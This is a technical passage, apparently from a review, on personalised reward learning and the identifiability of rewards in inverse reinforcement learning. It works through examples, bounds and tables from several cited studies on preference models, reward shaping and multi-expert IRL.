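Freezing the shared network makes the problem much smaller. If the head is a weighted sum of 32 features, the learner has to estimate only 32 weights, however large the network is. With preference queries, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, and its loss has no poor local minima, unlike a deep network's. Fine-tuning can also correct the features, but a handful of answers could distort a network trained on thousands of earlier ones.

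Yamada and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two. However, their new policies could train at length and receive rewards throughout, so the result doesn't show which is better for a user who answers ten questions.

The drawback of freezing is that the new task can depend only on information that the shared network kept. Yamada and colleagues therefore require that everything relevant to the new task was relevant to at least one training task. Their robot-arm experiment met this requirement for objects, because all the objects in the six test tasks had appeared in the 15 training tasks. If no training task depended on how full a cup was, the network may have discarded that information, and no new head could recover it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) makes the same point about any finite set of features, which limits the rewards a robot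 can learn.

Variety in the training tasks therefore matters. When Yamada and colleagues held the total amount of data constant in the robot-arm setting, training on many tasks with little data each gave better transfer than training on a few tasks with a lot. The quality of the behaviour mattered less, since in the walking experiment features learned from partly trained policies still worked well, and features learned from random actions did no worse than learning from scratch.

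### Two people, two sets of weights

The same design works with people in place of tasks. Suppose two features, brevity and detail, describe a language model's answers. A short answer has features (0.9, 0.2) and a detailed one has (0.5, 0.8). Ana's weights are (2, 1), so she cares more about brevity, and Ben's are (1, 3). Each person's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its features, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between the two answers' rewards into the probability that the person prefers one to the other.

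| Weights | Reward of the short answer | Reward of the detailed answer | Probability of choosing the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| Ben (1, 3) | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.20 |
| Average (1.5, 2) | 1.75 | 2.35 | 0.35 |

A model with the averaged weights predicts that everyone tends to prefer the detailed answer, which is right for Ben but wrong for Ana. More data from the two of them would not help, because no single set of weights gives both 0.55 and 0.20 for the same pair of answers.

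The benefit of knowing who is asking depends on how strongly people disagree. If Ana and Ben ask equally often, a system that doesn't know who is asking does best by always giving the detailed answer, which matches their choices 63% of the time. A system that knows can give Ana the short answer and Ben the detailed one, which matches their choices 68% of the time. The gain is small because Ana only slightly prefers the short answer.

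The example also shows why some questions are more informative than others. Ana's preference is so slight that she would have to answer this question about 400 times before her choices were two standard errors from an even split, while Ben would need about 11. Even then, their choices would reveal only one combination of the weights, 0.4 times the weight on brevity minus 0.6 times the weight on detail. Someone with weights (5, 3) would choose each answer with the same probability as Ana, so telling them apart would require a different pair of answers.

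### Learning the features from many raters

In practice nobody supplies the features. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn them together with the weights. Their reward-feature model, developed at Google DeepMind, gives person $h$ the reward

$$r_h(x,y)=\phi(x,y)\cdot w_h$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\phi$ a language model whose final layer outputs the features, and $w_h$ the person's weights. Training needs ordinary preference data plus an anonymous label for each rater. It adjusts the features and all the raters' weights at the same time. For a new user, the features stay frozen and the user's answers determine only the weights. Barreto and colleagues note that two other teams proposed the same architecture in 2025, one led by Shenfeld and the other by Bose.

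They suggest reading each feature as a criterion people use and each weight as how much a person values it, but the training data alone don't guarantee that this reading is correct. Doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every reward unchanged. So does replacing brevity and detail with two suitable mixtures of them and adjusting the weights to match. The predictions can therefore be right even if no feature corresponds to a criterion anyone would recognise.

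Barreto and colleagues also analysed how the error depends on the number of raters, $m$, and the number of answers from each, $n$. For a fixed model, the gap between its average loss on the training data and on the whole population is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

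$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies, on average, between one rater's answers, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies between raters. More answers per rater shrink only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term. If the two variances are 0.04 and 0.01 and $\delta$ is 5%, the bound is 0.062 with 60 raters giving 100 answers each. Unlimited answers from the same raters would lower it only to 0.061, but 600 raters giving 10 answers each would lower it to 0.015.

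For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is smallest when every answer comes from a different rater. That advice can't apply literally to the reward-feature model. If each rater has personal weights and answers only one question, almost any features can explain that answer with suitable weights, so the data would provide very little evidence about which features are right. Each rater has to answer enough questions to fit the weights and then test them.

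### Results with simulated users

Barreto and colleagues simulated raters so that they could vary how many there were and how much they disagreed. They defined 13 properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its share of words that also appear in the prompt. Each simulated rater liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 different raters. The model was not given the 13 properties and had to learn its features from the text and the raters' choices. The tests used 500 simulated raters who had not been part of training.

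With 60 training raters and 32 learned features, accuracy on the new users' choices rose with the number of answers they supplied:

| Answers from the new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Most of the improvement came within the first 30 answers, though that figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. Accuracy also rose with the number of training raters, and the advantage over a single shared reward was largest when the raters disagreed most.

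These results required a large amount of prior data, which is easy to overlook. Training went through 6,000 batches of 32 choices, or 192,000 choices in total, about 3,200 for each of the 60 raters. The simulated people also never made mistakes, and their preferences were exactly weighted sums, as the model assumes.

Barreto and colleagues took a reward model trained without labels showing which rater gave each answer, then fitted a personal final layer for each new user. With 10 answers per user, it did about as well as the same model without a personal layer. A personal layer is therefore not enough if the features come from training that averaged the raters together, probably because such training does little to preserve features on which people disagree.

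They also tried personalising in context, by placing a user's earlier choices in a language model's prompt and asking it to predict the next one. With 10 examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance, while the reward-feature model was right about 70% of the time. The comparison strongly favours the reward-feature model because it had already learned from thousands of choices based on the same 13 properties. Nothing in the prompt would indicate to a general language model that a user cares about the proportion of vowels. Both language models date from 2024, so the result doesn't show how newer ones would do.

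Barreto and colleagues also ran a test that replaced the artificial people with existing reward models, each trained on human preferences. They held out one model at a time and gave the learner 50 of its choices. The reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. This test is closer to real disagreement, but they had first removed every example on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority. That filtering makes personalisation look more useful than it would be on everyday prompts.

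### Inferring a code for the person

Poddar and colleagues (2024) brought the latent context variable to preferences in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Their method, VPL, infers a code $z$ as PEMIRL does, but from a person's ranked pairs instead of a trajectory. In its standard form, variational training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\big[\log P(D_h\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

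where $D_h$ is the person's choices, $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$ is a fixed prior. The first term rewards codes that make the person's choices probable. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior, which limits how much detail about each person the code can carry.

The code can change the reward in ways that a weighted sum cannot. But the penalty is zero if the encoder gives everyone the same distribution, so training may produce a reward model that ignores the code. InfoGAIL's policy ignored its code when it was trained without the mutual-information term.

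Poddar and colleagues had tested VPL only on people who had already supplied training data, so Barreto and colleagues used that case to compare their own model with VPL. The new model predicted 61.61% of the choices correctly, compared with the reported 61.49% for VPL. The two methods tied, and the comparison doesn't show which handles new people better.

### Reading examples without changing weights

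In-context methods feed a person's choices directly into a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and leave its parameters unchanged. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied what such a network can infer about someone unlike the people in its training data. They proved their main result for a simplified transformer with one layer, which predicts that a person prefers option $A$ to option $B$ with probability

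$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\, d_l^{\top}U\,d_q\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-t)}$$

Each example $l$ consists of the feature difference between two options, $d_l$, and the person's choice, $z_l$, which is 1 or −1. The vector $d_q$ is the feature difference between $A$ and $B$. Training on many people sets the matrix $U$, which then stays fixed. In effect, the network multiplies each $d_l$ by $z_l$, averages the results, and multiplies the average by $U$ to get the person's weights.

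This gives biased weights even with unlimited examples. Take a single feature that always differs by 1, and a person with weight $w$. The average approaches $\tanh(w/2)$, which flattens out as $w$ grows because someone who almost always chooses the better option can't choose it much more often. If $U$ is correct for people with a weight of 1, it underestimates everyone with stronger preferences:

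| True weight | Average of the choices | Inferred weight | True probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.65 | 88% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 2.09 | 98% | 89% |

With two features, the bias can reverse a prediction. Suppose the examples vary one feature at a time, so that a person with weights (4, 1) appears to have weights (2.09, 1). If a new option is better by 1 on the first feature and worse by 3 on the second, the true difference in reward is 1, and the person chooses the new option 73% of the time. The network computes a difference of −0.91 and predicts 29%.

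Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is impossible, even with expressive transformers and unlimited data, but this goes further than their proof. In the table, the true weight is exactly $2\,\mathrm{artanh}$ of the average, so a network that could apply this function would recover the weight from the choices. Logistic regression also recovers the weights from unlimited choices if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the questions vary enough. The bias comes from decoding every person's average with the same fixed matrix.

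Their remedy is to record how long people take to answer. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. A larger difference in reward, $\Delta$, makes the evidence build up faster, so people answer sooner and more consistently. With Sun and colleagues' choice of threshold, the averages satisfy

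$$\mathbb{E}[z]=\tanh(\Delta/2),\qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta},\qquad \Delta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

where $t$ is the response time. Dividing one average by the other removes the curve, and a fixed matrix can then decode the result for anyone. In the two-person example, Ana's expected time is 0.249 units and Ben's is 0.216. Ben's reward difference is seven times as large as Ana's, but he answers only 13% faster, so a single response time reveals little.

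For this reason the method averages choices and times over several people who share the same reward and answer the same questions. The guarantee requires this group to grow, along with the number of examples and the amount of training data. It does not cover a user whose preferences nobody else shares.

In a simulation, Sun and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, on two populations and tested it on a third. Adding response times raised its accuracy on people from the new population from 69.4% to 87.5%, and lowered its accuracy on people from the training populations from 92.5% to 90.5%. The gain for new people is large, though the simulated response times were generated with the same equations that the method uses.

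The improvement was smaller with real people. In an experiment on food choices, 42 participants each answered between 60 and 200 questions about pairs of risky options. After 16 examples from a new group, accuracy was 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without them. The features were based on each participant's own ratings of the foods, so the model's input already included what people liked, and the model had to learn only how they combined the ratings. Response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because a pause to drink coffee would look like indecision.

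### Whether models use the choices they read

A model that reads someone's earlier choices can improve its predictions without learning what the person prefers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples, so that the examples described a user with the opposite taste. Reward models trained to personalise in context kept 85.95% of their initially correct predictions after the swap.

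The models were still using the examples. Adding them raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its test accuracy was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts, such as recognising a user by the questions they had asked before.

Their own method, P-TTT, writes the choices into a small set of temporary parameters for each user. For each example, it takes the network's internal description of the chosen response, $k^+$, and of the rejected one, $k^-$, and changes a matrix $W$ in some of the layers:

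$$W\leftarrow W+\eta\,v\,(k^+-k^-)^{\top}$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $v$ is a direction associated with higher reward. A new response gains reward if it resembles the chosen responses and loses it if it resembles the rejected ones. In a simplified one-layer model, swapping all the labels exactly reverses the change that the examples make to the predicted preference. In experiments with full models, swapping the labels changed 77.81% of initially correct predictions.

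Wang and colleagues also compared several recent personalised reward models. PLUS (Nam and colleagues) writes a text summary of each user's preferences. SPL (Kim and Kim) and GPO (Zhao, Dang and Grover) encode the user's choices as a representation, as VPL does. They also tested the meta-learned base rewards of Cai and colleagues. The table gives accuracy for versions built on a language model with half a billion parameters.

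| Method | What represents the user | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | Nothing | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| VPL | Code | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| SPL | Code | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| GPO | Encoded choices | 50.5% | 55.4% | 50.3% |
| PLUS | Text summary | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| In-context examples | Choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Cai and colleagues | A few weights | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
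| P-TTT | Temporary parameters | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The two methods that adjust parameters for each user clearly outperform the others on two of the three datasets. On UF-P-4, most methods score within a few points of the shared reward. Wang and colleagues attribute VPL's weak results to information lost in compressing a user into a code, but VPL would score the same if its reward model had learned to ignore the code.

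All the users in these datasets are simulated. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 define them by different aspects of answer quality, and PersonalLLM defines them by combining existing reward models, which suits methods that represent a user by a few weights. On the real users in PRISM, Cai and colleagues' method improved on a shared reward by less than one point. The large gains in the table may therefore reflect how sharply the simulated users differ more than how much personalisation would help real users.

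### When a few weights are enough

A few weights can describe a person if the shared features include everything the person cares about and the person's reward is a weighted sum of them. A weighted sum still allows complicated rewards, because the features themselves can be complicated. Suppose someone likes answers of about 200 words. A weight on length alone can't express this, because it would always favour either longer or shorter answers. If the features are length $\ell$ and its square, weights of 400 and −1 give a reward of $400\ell-\ell^2$, which is highest at 200 words. For someone who prefers 100 words, only the weight on length changes, from 400 to 200.

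Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many features can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, with nothing in common to reuse for a new rater. With too few, it can't represent the differences between people. Their simulated users' preferences depended on 13 properties, but the model needed at least 32 learned features to stay accurate when users disagreed strongly.

If the learner can observe the context, the context can instead change the features themselves. For example, the penalty for being close to a stove should depend on how hot it is, so a feature that multiplies closeness by heat can keep the same weight at every temperature. Two cooks can share this feature but weight it differently. A cautious cook might have a weight of −4 and a relaxed one −1. At a closeness of 0.5 and a maximum heat of 1, their penalties are 2 and 0.5, and both fall to zero when the stove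 is cold.

A shared network can learn such a feature by itself if it receives the heat reading and the training data cover both hot and cold stoves. Similarly, Barreto and colleagues' features depend on the prompt as well as the response, so a feature could score short responses higher when the prompt requests a phone number and detailed ones higher when it asks about a medicine. Freezing the network fixes how context affects the features for every future user. If one cook starts to worry when the stove is warm and another only when it is glowing, a single weight on closeness multiplied by heat cannot describe both. The network would need separate features for moderate and extreme heat, and new users would have to answer questions about both.

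## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Suppose a person in a hallway always takes the left door, which leads to room L. A reward for going left explains this, and so does a reward for being in room L. Watching for another year would not distinguish the two rewards, because they predict the same choice every time. Their predictions differ only if someone swaps the doors, so that the left one leads to room R and the right one to room L.

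More demonstrations reduce errors from chance and from the demonstrator's mistakes, but they don't resolve this kind of ambiguity. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine the true reward. With the doors in one position, the person's reward is not identifiable.

### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of changes to a reward that never affect the optimal policy. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the discounted difference in potential to the reward of each step:

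$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose room L has a potential of 10, every other state has a potential of 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Entering the room then adds 9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. If the person leaves on the next step, discounting reduces that loss to 9, which cancels the gain. If the person stays forever, they lose 1 on every step, and these discounted losses also add up to 9. The discounted return of every trajectory from the same starting state changes by the same amount, so the best trajectory remains the best.

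This is potential-based reward shaping, which designers use to guide a learner with extra rewards during training. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, may make the optimal policy worse in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known faults in shaping to extra rewards that don't have the potential-based form. For example, a robot that gets a bonus for each step towards a goal may walk back and forth to keep collecting it, unless it loses reward for steps away. The term $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ in Fu and colleagues' version of adversarial IRL has the same form as potential-based shaping.

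Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains in the maximum-entropy model. They assumed that the learner already knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities and the environment's dynamics, which removes every problem that more data could solve. They then proved that one can choose any value function $V$ whatsoever, meaning any claim about how much future reward the person expects from each state, and find exactly one reward that fits both it and the observed policy:

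$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and the noise in the person's choices has scale 1. Setting $V=0$ everywhere gives $\log \pi(a|s)$, which is what the simple form of adversarial IRL learned.

The formula leaves one free number per state. In a house with a hallway and two rooms, and two actions in each, the reward has six numbers. The policy provides only three independent numbers, since the two action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so three reward numbers remain free. A grid of 100 cells leaves 100 free.

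In the doors example, suppose the person takes the left door 90% of the time and returns to the hallway after every visit. The table shows three of the infinitely many rewards that fit this behavior.

| Extra reward for going left | Extra reward for room L over room R | Goes left now | Goes left after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.10 | 1.22 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.44 | 90% | 10% |

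### A second environment or discount factor

If going left carries an extra reward $p$ and room L carries an extra reward $q$, the log-odds of going left in the maximum-entropy model are $p + 0.9q$ in the original house and $p - 0.9q$ after the swap. If the person goes left 90% of the time before the swap and 20% after it, the two equations give $p = 0.41$ and $q = 1.99$. The person mostly wants room L but also slightly prefers going left.

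A different discount factor also separates the two. Someone with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 has log-odds of $p + 0.5q$. They would go left 90% of the time if they valued only going left, and 77% if they valued only the room. A known deadline can also separate them, because on the last step there is no time left to enjoy the room and the choice depends on $p$ alone.

Cao and colleagues gave a general condition for two environments to settle the reward up to a constant. Let the environments have dynamics $P_1$ and $P_2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. They are "value-distinguishing" if the equation

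$$W_1(s) - \gamma_1\sum_{s'} P_1(s'|s,a)W_1(s') = W_2(s) - \gamma_2\sum_{s'} P_2(s'|s,a)W_2(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only when $W_1$ or $W_2$ is the same in all states. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same altered reward, the altered reward fits both sets of behaviour, and no amount of data will rule it out.

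The two houses fail this test, even though they distinguish a preference for going left from a preference for room L. If the hallway has a potential of −1 and both rooms have 0, leaving the hallway earns an extra 1 and returning to it earns 0.9 less, in either house. So we can't tell from the demonstrations how much the person likes the hallway compared with the rooms. This ambiguity doesn't matter while the person has to alternate between the hallway and the rooms, but it would matter in a house where people can stay in a room.

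A second environment can help rule out shaped rewards in Cao and colleagues' setting because their rewards depend only on the current state and action. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, but their rewards can also depend on the next state, so a shaping bonus for entering room L still applies to that room when the doors swap. In the original house, Cao and colleagues' rewards must represent the same bonus as a bonus for going left. After the swap, that bonus still rewards going left and predicts the wrong behaviour. If the reward may depend on the next state, shaped versions remain indistinguishable in all environments with the same discount factor, but they also lead to the same behaviour there.

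The second environment should differ substantially from the first, because real estimates contain errors. Suppose each door leads to the wrong room 5% of the time, instead of the doors being swapped. The log-odds become $p + 0.81q$, which differs from the original by only $0.09q$. An error of 0.1 in this difference changes the estimate of $q$ by 1.1. With swapped doors, the difference is $1.8q$, and the same error changes the estimate by only 0.06. Cao and colleagues warn that this sensitivity largely determines whether the result is useful in practice.

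An assumption about the reward can also remove the ambiguity. Fu and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, which rules out a bonus for going left. Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues' condition for identifying such a reward was unclear about the role of actions and too weak on some readings, and they proved a precise version. When the dynamics are deterministic, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if different actions in some third state can lead to them, or if a chain of such links connects them. Rooms L and R are linked through the hallway, so a single house is enough to compare them. But if the person really just likes going left, the method will give room L a reward 2.44 higher than room R's, and the demonstrations will contain no sign that the assumption is wrong.

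### Several experts with the same reward

Value-distinguishing is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent calculation. They list the equations that relate the two experts' policies to their unknown value functions, with one equation for each state and action, and count how many are independent, which is the rank of a matrix. With $|S|$ states there are $2|S|$ unknowns, and one degree of freedom always remains because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the policies. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is $2|S|-1$. For three experts, the required rank is $3|S|-1$. The example of the two houses has three states, so the required rank is 5, but its matrix has rank 4.

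When the experts differ only in their discount factors, Rolland and colleagues' condition depends on whether the available actions lead to sufficiently different places. If people could choose to stay in a room or leave it, observing two people with different discount factors would be enough to identify the reward of the whole house without changing the doors. The learner must know both discount factors, and both people must have the same reward.

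Rolland and colleagues checked the condition on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair met it. Two versions of a 100-cell grid, one where moves went astray 40% of the time and one where they did 20% of the time, also met it. In both settings, the reward they recovered matched the true one up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues proved that demonstrations from any number of experts can't identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of what the experts do. For example, a person who can't affect the wind would behave the same whether or not their reward included a large bonus for windy weather. Such cases are common in economics, where prices and demand often change regardless of what one firm does.

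Demonstrations that don't fully identify the reward may still be enough to find an optimal policy in a new environment, though. Rolland and colleagues also derived a condition for when every reward that fits the observed experts gives an optimal policy there. The condition holds when observing another expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid with 400 states and random wind, four experts under different wind distributions left the true reward unidentified but were enough to obtain optimal policies for any other wind distribution. They suspect that the number four is related to the number of possible wind directions.

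Knowing the reward's features helps even more. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm's investment decisions, with 400 states that combine the firm's capital and productivity. Identification required a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. Once they told the learner that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, two experts were enough to identify it exactly. These results cover small, fully known models with experts who follow the maximum-entropy policy. Rolland and colleagues extended the theory to other forms of randomness in people's choices, but left open whether any of them describes real people better.

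### Learning from a person's corrections

So far, the learner has no control over which demonstrations it receives. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The person has a hidden reward $\theta$ that covers lasting concerns, such as health or courtesy to pedestrians, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking the car. The person wants the agent to maximise the sum of the two rewards, both of which depend only on the state.

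If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the hidden reward by adding known task rewards and observing what the person does. Suppose being in a draughty room has a hidden reward of −0.3, and the person can either stay there or move to a neutral room worth 0. With no task reward, the person leaves, so the hidden reward is at most 0. With a task reward of 0.5 for staying, they stay, so the hidden reward is at least −0.5. With 0.25, they leave, so the hidden reward is between −0.5 and −0.25. Each task halves the remaining range, and a single task can do so for every state at once. The number of demonstrations therefore grows as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error, and doesn't depend on the number of states. Seven tasks are enough for an error below 0.01. However, each demonstration has to show what the person would do from every starting state, which would normally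 take many trajectories.

Usually the agent can't pick its tasks. In that case, it proposes a policy for each task as it comes, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the policy falls short by more than $\epsilon$. Amin and colleagues' algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards still considered possible and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm encloses the other half in a new, smaller one. With $d$ unknown rewards, the total number of mistakes is at most

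$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

For $d=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this gives an upper bound of about 1,065 mistakes. The bound is large because the new ellipsoid can be up to 96% of the size of the old one. Amin and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm makes at least a number of mistakes proportional to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. If the person corrects the agent with single trajectories instead of complete policies, the upper bound grows by a factor of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$. In that version, the person starts from the state where the agent went wrong, since their own route might never pass through it.

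The bound limits how often the agent errs but doesn't guarantee that it ever learns $\theta$. If every task has the same environment and no task reward, the agent can keep copying the first demonstration and learn no more about $\theta$ than it would in ordinary IRL. It may then make a mistake on an unfamiliar task, even after years of good behaviour.

Amin and colleagues also considered an intermediate case where the environment is fixed but the agent can choose the task rewards. The agent can then identify $\theta$ if the available policies visit sufficiently different mixtures of states. This requires rewards to depend only on the state. If the person might simply like going left, offering a bonus $x$ for room R changes the log-odds to $p + 0.9q - 0.9x$. The agent already knows $x$ and the sum $p + 0.9q$, so it learns nothing more about $p$ and $q$.

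### When the data miss part of the environment

Cao and colleagues assumed that the learner knows where every action leads. A robot that learns from a fixed set of recordings often doesn't know this. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, studied this case for an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. The learner has recordings of the expert and a second set from someone who may explore more. The aim is to find all the rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, without choosing among them.

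If nobody in the recordings ever opens the right door, more recordings of people going left will never show where it leads. A reward of 1 for room L and 5 for a balcony that the expert never visits is compatible with the expert's behaviour if the right door leads to a cupboard, but not if it leads to the balcony. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define two sets of rewards that the data can determine. The smaller set contains the rewards that are compatible with the expert's behaviour no matter what lies behind the unopened doors, and the larger set contains those that are compatible under at least one possibility. The true set of compatible rewards always lies between the two, and they proved that no learnable sets enclose it more tightly.

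The smaller set is never empty, because a reward of 0 for each of the expert's actions and −1 for any other action always fits, though that reward only restates the expert's policy. If the recordings cover every state and action, the two sets become equal, but they still contain more than one reward. A reward for going left and a reward for being in room L explain the expert's behavior equally well, even after someone has opened both doors.

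With limited data, the estimated sets may be wrong. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO therefore shrinks the smaller set and enlarges the larger one. With high probability, every reward in the smaller set then makes the expert optimal, and the larger set contains every reward that does. A designer could check a proposed reward against both sets before training a robot on it.

### More people in the same house

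Multi-task IRL usually adds people with different rewards rather than houses with different doors. Suppose a hundred people live in identical houses. Each person has their own $p$ and $q$, but the learner can infer only $p + 0.9q$ from their choices, so it has a hundred equations for two hundred unknowns. Pooling the recordings may improve coverage, since one person may open a door that another never touches, but it doesn't provide the missing equations.

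Tran and colleagues learn many people's rewards in a single environment, so they need an extra assumption. In each state, a weighted average of the actions' rewards must equal a value the user specifies in advance. If the weights are equal and the value is always 0, both rooms have the same average reward. The learner then attributes every choice of door to a preference for left or right, and it will predict badly after a swap if people actually care about the rooms.

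Different houses can provide the missing information even if the learner never sees the same person twice. Suppose half of the hundred people live in houses with swapped doors, and which house they live in is unrelated to what they like. The learner can then work out the average $p$ and $q$ of the whole group from the average log-odds in each half, just as it could for one person seen in two houses. A prior learned from this group can guide the learner when a new person provides demonstrations in only one house.

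Meta-learning can't produce such a prior if all the training tasks have the same layout, because a reward tied to the left door and a reward tied to the room do equally well on held-out demonstrations. PEMIRL's reward still worked after the barrier in the maze moved. Since PEMIRL's training tasks all had the same layout, this was probably due to its separate state reward.

A good prior can also be wrong about a particular person. Suppose it gives a 95% probability that a new user wants room L and a 5% probability that they like the left door, perhaps because it is easier to push. Under either reward, the user chooses the preferred door with 90% probability. If this user actually likes the left door, a thousand demonstrations in the original house leave the probability of that explanation at 5%. Two demonstrations of going left after the doors have been swapped raise it to 81%.

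## How much data the training tasks require

A learner gets its prior over rewards from training tasks, which people or simulators have to produce. The total data requirement depends on four separate quantities: how many training tasks there are, how many demonstrations or answers each one needs, how many steps the learner takes in a simulator, and how much data the new task needs.

### Four separate costs

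The table takes one experiment for each of the main methods. "Needed" means that the learner has to generate its own trajectories during training.

| Method and experiment | Training tasks | Data per training task | Simulator steps in training | Data for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Habryka, gridworld | 2 | 1,000 demonstrations | None, but known dynamics | 1 or 2 demonstrations |
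| MandRIL, simulated houses | 1,004 | 5 demonstrations | None, but known dynamics | 5 demonstrations |
| PEMIRL, maze | 100 | Not reported | 32 million | 1 demonstration, plus 5.4 million steps if the maze changes |
| SMILe, running speeds | 31 | 4 to 64 demonstrations | Needed | At least 1 demonstration |
| Wang, Li and Chan, lane changes | 2 | 3,000 demonstrations | Needed | About 10 demonstrations |
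| Hejna and Sadigh, opening a drawer | 250 | 6,000 answers | None, uses stored clips | About 1,250 answers, plus practice |
| Barreto and colleagues, simulated raters | 60 | About 3,200 answers | None | 10 to 30 answers |
| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | About 640 | About 6 conversations | None | About 6 conversations |

People could not realistically have supplied some of these data. Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds per query. At that rate, people would have needed 1,250 to 2,080 hours to give the 1.5 million training answers that Hejna and Sadigh used.

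Collecting millions of training steps is much faster in a simulator than on a physical robot. Yu and colleagues report that 32 million steps in the maze took about two hours on one graphics card, and 13.8 million steps with the ant took about 40 hours. A physical robot that takes ten steps a second would need 37 days for the maze. Retraining after the barrier moves would take another six days, even though the user may have spent only a minute on the demonstration.

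MandRIL has no such requirement because it works with known dynamics, and in SpriteWorld it also needed no demonstrations for training. Instead, Xu and colleagues used the true rewards of the 1,000 training tasks to compute how often the expert visits each state, and stored the results. This gives the learner the same information as unlimited demonstrations of every task.

### Why the training tasks have to differ

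Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analysed the design in which all tasks share their features and each has its own head. The learner fits the features on $t$ training tasks with $n$ examples each, freezes them, and fits a new head on $m$ examples of the new task. Its excess error is how much worse it predicts than someone who knows the true features and head. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that this error is at most about

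$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H})+t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

$C(\mathcal{H})$ measures the complexity of the shared features and $C(\mathcal{F})$ that of a single head. For simple models, both are roughly the number of parameters to learn. The left-hand term is the error from imperfect features. It shrinks with more training data and with greater diversity of the training tasks, $\nu$. The right-hand term is the error from fitting the new head, and only data from the new task reduce it.

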